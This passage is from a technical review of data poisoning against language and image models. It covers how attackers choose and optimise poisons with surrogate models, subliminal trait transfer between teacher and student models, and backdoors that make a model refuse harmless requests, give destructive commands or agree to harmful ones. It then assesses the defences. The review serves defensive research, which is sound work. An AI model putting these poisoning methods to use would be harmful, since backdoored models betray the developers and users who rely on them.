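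Further training can weaken plain poisons. The English-to-German backdoor weakened when the model continued training on clean data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes a similar loss with poisons that favour one of two named entities. Before any fine-tuning, these poisons shifted models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights by roughly similar amounts. After the models were trained to follow instructions, the smallest kept about 40% of the shift, while those with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights kept less than 15%. A surrogate might help an attacker find poisons that survive such training, but neither study tests this.

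A surrogate is more clearly useful to an attacker who has to hide the unwanted behaviour. Wallace and colleagues and Bouaziz and colleagues both optimised their poisons to hide it. The poisons in *Winter Soldier* still look like gibberish, and simple filters catch them.

### Choosing among plain examples

A surrogate could also help an attacker choose which plain examples to use. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) studied this choice for fine-tuning, with an attacker who may add only a few examples. They varied only which requests carried the trigger, keeping the model, trigger, unwanted behaviour and number of poisons fixed. Across three tasks on LLaMA-3-8B, the attack's success rate ranged from 3% to 80% depending on the set of poisons.

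To find strong sets, they fine-tuned the model on several hundred random sets and trained a small text model to predict each set's effect from its wording. They used its predictions to pick promising sets, then tested those by fine-tuning the original model on them. Finally, they tested ten chosen sets and ten random ones, unchanged, on nine other models, five of them from the LLaMA family.

| Unwanted behaviour | Average random set, LLaMA-3-8B | Chosen set, LLaMA-3-8B | Other models on which the best chosen set beat the best random set |
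|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | 4% | 72% | 6 of 9 |
| Giving a destructive command | 39% | 92% | 4 of 9 |
| Agreeing to harmful requests | 28% | 67% | 6 of 9 |

On LLaMA-3-8B itself, choosing the set made a very large difference. On other models, the chosen sets did better in 16 of 27 comparisons. If each comparison were a fair coin toss, they would do at least that well about 22% of the time. Muhamed and colleagues say that the properties of effective sets "partially generalize across architectures", which seems to overstate the evidence.

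The transfer test also favours the attacker because it compares the best of ten chosen sets with the best of ten random ones separately for each victim. An attacker who could not see the victim would not know which set was best. The comparison uses the loss on the unwanted response instead of the success rate, and many of the gaps are tiny. For refusals, eight of the nine gaps were 0.04 or less. The exception was LLaMA-3.1-8B, the direct successor of the model the researchers used to choose the sets, where the loss was 0.26 for the best chosen set and 0.42 for the best random one.

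The researchers also chose sets using an influence estimate that takes less compute. They calculated it separately on each of ten models and tried every set on all ten. In 30 comparisons, the best set for a victim never came from the victim's own estimate. They take this as proof that such estimates are specific to one model and do not transfer. But the estimates could equally have been poor on every model, so that it did not matter which one supplied them. If all ten sources were equally good, the victim's own would come first in only about three of the 30 comparisons.

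Luo and colleagues had more success with influence estimates in fine-tuning, though they aimed to change a model's behaviour openly rather than attack it. They used the estimates to choose 2.5% of the training examples, then rewrote the responses to encourage models to decline unanswerable questions. In four models, this had a larger effect than rewriting random examples. But they calculated the estimates separately for each model in these experiments, so the results do not show how useful a surrogate would be.

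The choice of poisons probably mattered so much in *Pick Your Poison* because there were so few of them. In the LLaMA-3-8B experiments in the table, the attacker had between two and five. The paper deliberately used the smallest number at which attacks began to succeed, where one good or bad poison can decide the outcome. Souly and colleagues used hundreds of poisons in pretraining and did not select them for effectiveness. Careful selection might lower that number, but no one has tested it in pretraining.

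### Subliminal learning and shared starting weights

Some training data affects one model strongly and another hardly at all. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an example, which they named subliminal learning. In the set-up described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and then have it write sequences of numbers. They remove anything that isn't a number and fine-tune a "student" model on the sequences. The student sometimes starts to name cats as its favourite animal. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), the original finding applies when both models come from the same base model.

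A simplified calculation shows why a shared start could matter. Suppose that the student has weights $\theta_0$ and the teacher has weights $\theta_0+d$, where $d$ is small and contains the trait. For some input, let $g$ be the gradient of the student's output with respect to its weights. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $g\cdot d$. If the student takes a step of size $\alpha$ to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by $\alpha(g\cdot d)\,g$. The part of this change that points towards the teacher is proportional to

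$$\alpha\,(g\cdot d)\,g\cdot d=\alpha\,(g\cdot d)^2\ge 0 .$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. A student with different starting weights has a different gradient, $h$, and its output differs from the teacher's by some other amount, $r$. Its step contributes $\alpha\,r\,(h\cdot d)$, which can be positive or negative. The same problem arises for poisons made on a surrogate when the victim's gradients point in a different direction from the surrogate's.

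Several experiments fit this account. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student became better at counting letters after training on unrelated answers from a teacher with the same base model. A student from a different base model scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that transfer requires shared initial weights.

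Tang, Anand and Paulo, in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026), found that surrogates do not matter for poisoning language models. They used families of small models whose developers had varied the initial weights and the training data separately. They counted how often a student preferred the teacher's favourite animal more strongly than every control student did. For those students, they also measured the increase in the animal's probability, in percentage points.

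| Shared by teacher and student | Pythia: share above all controls | Pythia: median gain | OLMo: share above all controls | OLMo: median gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Data only | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

"Data" here means the order of the training data for Pythia and the collection of documents for OLMo. The effect was far stronger when the teacher and student were the same model, but some of it remained when they shared neither initial weights nor data. Shared initial weights preserved more of the effect than a shared data order in the Pythia models, but had no such advantage in the OLMo models. The median gains exclude students that did not beat every control, so the typical gain across all students was smaller in most rows.

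The effect can also weaken or disappear for reasons unrelated to the choice of model. Nief and colleagues found it when they fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights, but not when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues observed it when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model, so LoRA is not essential. In Nief and colleagues' experiments, the effect also depended on the instructions that preceded each conversation. In one test, a student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when those instructions matched the ones used in training, but in only 13% when the researchers left them out.

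An attacker using this kind of data would do best with a surrogate that has the same starting weights as the victim. The attacker can get one if the developer fine-tunes a public model, but not if the developer pretrains a model from a secret seed. Huang and colleagues had seen the same contrast with images.

Ordinary prose transfers biases between models more easily than numbers do. In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026), Draganov and colleagues had a biased teacher model write answers to open-ended tasks. The answers transferred the bias between model families such as Gemma and GPT, even after the researchers had removed explicit mentions of it.

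## What defenders can do without knowing the surrogates

A developer usually knows little about the attacker's surrogates. In 2020 Geiping and colleagues concluded that strong differential privacy was the only existing defence that could even partly stop gradient matching, their single-surrogate attack. Researchers have since reported defences that reduce the model's accuracy less and cut the attack's success to almost nothing. But few report testing these defences against poisons made with an ensemble, or against an attacker who plans for the defence. Poisons that work on several networks might also keep working after more changes to the data or the training procedure.

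### Filtering the data before training

A filter removes training examples that look unusual by some measure, so it works only if the attack disturbs what the filter measures. Many image filters measure features, so a feature-collision poison should stand out, because it is labeled "dog" but its features are close to those of bird images. Gradient matching does not require this mismatch, and Geiping and colleagues found that poisons made this way spread through feature space much like clean images.

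One test applied an outlier filter to six sets of poisons made with one surrogate. The poisons made up 4% of the training set, or about 2,000 of the 5,000 images in one class. When the filter removed 10% of that class, it caught 248 poisons, while random removal would have caught 200. At 20%, it caught 467, compared with 400 for random removal, and left more than 1,500 in place.

Some data filters work better. *Delta-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared several on 500 gradient-matching poisons in CIFAR-10. Spectral signatures, a feature-based filter, caught 97% of the poisons, but the paper's figures imply that it flagged about 35,000 of the 50,000 images. A filter based on spatial frequencies, which measure how finely pixel values vary across an image, caught 94% and flagged about 4,600. It was trained on synthetic images with artificial backdoor patterns, so it needed no examples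 of this attack. It probably worked because the optimised changes add fine-grained noise that photographs lack. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) also reports a statistical test that detected gradient matching on CIFAR-10.

The poisons in *Winter Soldier*, an attack that teaches a language model a secret sequence, were easier to detect. Bouaziz and colleagues ran a ready-made quality classifier on the poisoned data, and it rated every poison as low quality. An attacker can change a pixel slightly without anyone noticing, but replacing a word changes the text outright, and their method did not try to keep the poisons readable. They say a perplexity filter would also work, but they give only the poisons' average perplexity, 8.6, and no figure for ordinary text. They also do not report how much clean text either filter would discard, and they made the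 poisons with a single surrogate. Fluent examples of an unwanted behaviour, which need no surrogate, would probably be harder for a quality filter to catch.

Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators inspected images and missed over 86% of clean-label poisons. Han and colleagues' own filter, SAGE, starts from 22 images that an expert has examined closely: two clean images from each of ten classes and two confirmed poisons. A network trained on a different dataset compares every other image with these. The filter removes an image if the confirmed poisons account for at least half of its total similarity score, in which closer matches count for more.

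They compared SAGE with four other defences on gradient matching, using 20 sets of 500 poisons and ResNet-18 victims trained from scratch. With a perturbation bound of 16, the results were:

| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy | Images removed | Poisons among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 94.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Deep k-NN, which compares labels with those of neighbours | 10% | 90.1% | 225 | 39 |
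| Meta-Sift, which ranks images by how clean they seem | 40% | 89.5% | 1,000 | 51 |
| EPIC, which drops isolated images during training | 5% | 87.9% | 20,174 | 60 |
| Confusion Training, which adds mislabelled clean images to expose poisons | 15% | 90.5% | not reported | not reported |
| SAGE | 5% | 89.9% | 897 | 480 |

SAGE was by far the best at finding poisons, but the attack success rates are harder to interpret. Deep k-NN removed fewer than 0.5% of the images and left 461 poisons in place, yet accuracy fell by almost five points and attack success fell by 85 points. Removing so few images should hardly affect accuracy, so the defended networks may also have been trained differently from the undefended ones in some other way, which could have weakened the attack too.

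EPIC's result is also odd, because it caught 60 poisons when removing 40% of the images at random would have caught about 200. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022), which introduced EPIC, argues that only some poisons are effective and that these become isolated in gradient space. If so, a defence could work by removing a small number of effective poisons.

Han and colleagues do not report using an ensemble. They suggest that an attacker could weaken SAGE by making the poisons less alike, though this might make the poisons less effective. They do not test this.

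### Differentially private training

Differential privacy limits how much any one example can affect the finished model. Let $D$ and $D'$ be training sets that differ in one example, $A$ a training procedure that involves chance, and $S$ any set of possible models. The procedure is differentially private, with parameters $a$ and $b$, if

$$\Pr[A(D)\in S]\le e^{a}\,\Pr[A(D')\in S]+b .$$

Let $S$ be the set of models that give the target the attacker's label, and suppose $a=0.1$ and $b$ is negligible. If clean training produces such a model 1% of the time, altering one example can raise the chance to at most about 1.1%. Altering $k$ examples can multiply the chance by up to $e^{ka}$. For 500 examples this factor is $e^{50}$, so the bound allows any probability up to 1. Only experiments can show whether the method protects a model when 1% of the training examples are poisoned.

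The training program usually shortens an example's gradient if it exceeds a set length, then adds random noise before updating the weights. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) recommends this approach because the developer does not have to identify the poisons. The approach prevented a targeted attack that used a single poison, the case in which the formal guarantee is strongest.

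Gradient matching with 500 poisons was much harder to stop. To bring its success rate below 15%, Geiping and colleagues had to add so much noise that the network lost over 20 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10. They shortened the gradient of each batch instead of each image, which takes less computation but does not provide the formal guarantee. They also tested an attacker who knew the noise level and allowed for it when designing the poisons, which effectively countered the defense.

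### Augmentation and purification

Augmentation takes a developer almost no effort, and it greatly weakens gradient matching when the attacker has not planned for it. But it offers little protection if the attacker designs the poisons using the same kinds of augmentation.

Augmentation is also the only defence here with results for ensembles. Even when only the victim used it, poisons made on eight surrogates seem to have withstood it much better than poisons made on one, and the *MetaPoison* poisons, made on 24, lost little of their success. Defences tested against poisons made on one surrogate may therefore look stronger than they would against an ensemble.

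Purification slightly changes every training image to try to destroy the poisons' fine detail. *PUREVQ-GAN* (Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues, 2025) compared several such methods with EPIC. The attack was again gradient matching with a 1% budget, against ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 94.8% |
| EPIC | 10% | 85.1% |
| Friendly Noise, which adds small noise to every image | 0% | 91.2% |
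| JPEG compression | 0% | 90.0% |
| PureGen, energy-based version | 1% | 93.0% |
| PureGen, diffusion version | 0% | 90.9% |
| PureVQ-GAN | 0% | 92.8% |

PureGen adjusts each image over hundreds of steps towards what a generative model has learned about ordinary images. PureVQ-GAN needs only one pass. It divides the image into an 8 × 8 grid, replaces the description of each cell with the nearest of 512 stored patterns, and rebuilds the image from these. Each choice takes 9 bits, so the whole description takes 576 bits, compared with 24,576 for the original pixels. Small changes to the pixels mostly disappear in the process.

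These results show that a developer can stop the standard attack while losing about two points of accuracy, a tenth of the loss from differential privacy. Even JPEG compression was enough. But the attack was fairly weak. Its 44% success rate without a defence is close to the 45% that poisons from a single ResNet-18 achieved in the common benchmark, and the paper does not mention an ensemble. Branch and colleagues report no test against an attacker who knew about their method, though they describe it as a bottleneck "that attackers cannot bypass". Augmentation had also looked like a good defence until attackers allowed for it.

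Purification can also fail against other clean-label attacks. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) describes an attack that uses a trigger. A diffusion-based purifier reduced the attack's success rate from 98% to 78% on a dataset derived from CIFAR-10 and from 72% to 51% on one derived from ImageNet.

### Dividing the data and taking a vote

All the defences so far depend on what the poisons are like. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, developed one that depends only on how many there are:

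1. Compute a number from each training example, such as the sum of its pixel values, and use it to assign the example to one of $k$ parts.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Give a test image the label that most models choose.

Inserting or deleting an example changes only one part of the training data, so it can affect only one model. The proof assumes that the attacker can make that model vote for any label. The guarantee therefore holds whether the attacker used one surrogate, a staggered ensemble or the victim's own weights. Levine and Feizi fix the seed of every model, and the guarantee would hold even if the attacker knew all the seeds.

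Let $n_1$ be the number of votes for the winning label and $n_2$ the number for its strongest rival. Let $t$ be 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The prediction cannot change as long as the number of insertions and deletions is at most

$$\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2-t}{2}\right\rfloor .$$

Suppose 250 models vote on a photograph, with 120 votes for "bird", 90 for "dog" and 40 spread over other labels. Each model the attacker turns from "bird" to "dog" narrows the lead by two. After 15 such changes the count is 105 to 105, and if "bird" wins ties, the prediction is unchanged. The prediction is therefore safe from any 15 insertions or deletions. Altering an image counts as a deletion and an insertion, because the change may move it to another part, so the guarantee covers seven altered images.

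The certified guarantees on real data cover only small attacks. For at least half of CIFAR-10's test images, Levine and Feizi could guarantee that the prediction would not change if an attacker made up to nine insertions or deletions in the training set, or altered up to four images. A 1% budget allows 500 altered images, and even the five-image attacks that occasionally succeeded with *MetaPoison* exceed the four-image limit.

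A guarantee against 500 altered images would have to cover 1,000 insertions and deletions, which requires a lead of at least 2,000 votes. The developer would need at least 2,000 models, each trained on about 25 images, and with exactly 2,000 the vote would have to be unanimous. With fewer models, 500 poisons spread evenly over the parts would still make up 1% of each model's training images. The attack might still fail because each model would have fewer images to learn from, but the theorem does not guarantee that.

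*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) notes that such methods may require the developer to train and store thousands of models, run all of them for each prediction, and collect up to thousands of times more data than a single classifier needs.

Later work improves the results but does not remove this obstacle. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains stronger guarantees by reusing each example in several models according to a fixed pattern. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) needs far fewer parts because it calculates how robust each model is instead of assuming the worst case, but it covers only changed labels, so it does not apply to clean-label poisons. *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion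 Denoising* (2024) limits both the size of the changes and the number of poisons.

Defences that vote among models trained on separate parts of the data may have little room for improvement. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper limit on how many poisoned examples any defence can tolerate, which depends on how few examples are needed to learn the task. If the conjecture is true, these voting defences come within a constant factor of that limit, provided each model learns as efficiently as possible from its data.

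### Tracing a wrong prediction back to its poisons

A developer who discovers a misclassified example can try to find the training images responsible. Influence functions, which *Infusion* used to design poisons, can also estimate how much each training image contributed to a prediction. Used directly, they work poorly against gradient matching. In tests by Li and colleagues, the standard estimate found 17.4% of the poisons, and over 99% of the images it flagged were clean.

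Delta-Influence measures how each training image's estimated influence changes when the misclassified image is altered. It blurs, rotates or recolours the misclassified image, pairs it with a random label, and recomputes the estimates after each change. A poisoned training image was made to affect one image with one label, so its influence should fall sharply each time. A clean image's influence may fall after some changes but seldom after nearly all of them. The method flags images whose influence falls in almost every case, and the developer retrains without them.

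On CIFAR-10, it found only about 97 of the 500 poisons (19.4%). Yet retraining without the flagged images reduced the attack's success rate to 0%, with accuracy at 91.0%. When Li and colleagues instead removed the other 403 poisons, the success rate stayed at 100%. They conclude that a small group of poisons causes nearly all of the effect, which is similar to the argument behind EPIC.

The comparison does not fully establish this. Only 3.3% of the flagged images were poisons, so the first retraining also left out some 2,800 clean images, while the second left out no clean images. Removing those clean images may have helped, and the researchers do not report a test that removed only the 97 poisons. The results are also averages over three seeds with one target per run, so 0% and 100% probably mean none and all of three attacks. The paper does not mention poisons made on an ensemble, whose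 effect might be spread more evenly.

Delta-Influence also requires someone to notice the misclassified target. In Geiping and colleagues' luggage scanner example, the first sign of the attack could be a dangerous bag that has already passed through. Starting from a known poison instead of the target did not work on CIFAR-10, where the attack's success rate remained at 100%.

Xu and colleagues advise developers to look for vulnerable test images before an attack by finding those that clean networks often misclassify during training. These images tend to be easier targets, and developers can protect them by inspecting them manually or checking whether several models agree. The finished network's confidence is not a reliable way to find them. In one test, attacks succeeded on 47% of victims when clean networks had classified the target image correctly almost throughout training. When the record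 was less consistent, attacks succeeded on 91%, although the finished networks were at least as confident about those images.

If the true label is unknown, the developer can measure how often the networks give their most common answer. But among 200 random airplane images, this score had a correlation of only −0.095 with gradient matching's success. These extra checks also protect only images that the developer has in advance. Xu and colleagues do not mention ensembles.

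### Controlling where the data comes from

Geiping and colleagues argue that the best protection is to secure the whole process by which data reaches the model. Provenance records show where each example came from and whether anyone has changed it since, so a developer can use them to exclude untrusted sources and limit how much any one source contributes. Neither measure depends on how the attacker designed the poisons.

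To protect the model, a limit on training data has to reduce the attacker's share of that data. Training on a random subset reduces the number of poisons but leaves their share unchanged. When Geiping and colleagues removed a random half of the victim's ImageNet data, all five attacks still succeeded. When they removed 70%, three of five succeeded.

Reducing the share does help, though the effect is gradual. Xu and colleagues measured gradient matching's success on images of dogs at several budgets:

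| Poison budget | Hard targets | Easy targets |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 74% | 96% |
| 0.25% | 59% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 66% |

A developer could limit each source to 1% of the images in a class, which in CIFAR-10 is 50 images, or 0.1% of the dataset. This limit is well below the share that the most common source supplied in Schwarzschild and colleagues' image searches. It would make attacks from one source much less reliable, but an attacker with an easy target could still succeed more often than not.

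Limiting the percentage of training data that comes from each source protects a language model less as the dataset grows, because Souly and colleagues needed almost the same number of plain poisoned documents to create a backdoor with a larger dataset. A developer would have to limit the number of documents from each source instead.

Provenance could also make voting more useful. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the guarantee from separate images to other kinds of objects, as long as changing one object cannot affect which part another belongs to. A developer could treat each contributor as one object and put everything they supply into the same part. In the example with 250 models, the prediction would then withstand 15 hostile contributors, however many poisons each supplied, if the attacker could not pose as more than 15 people.
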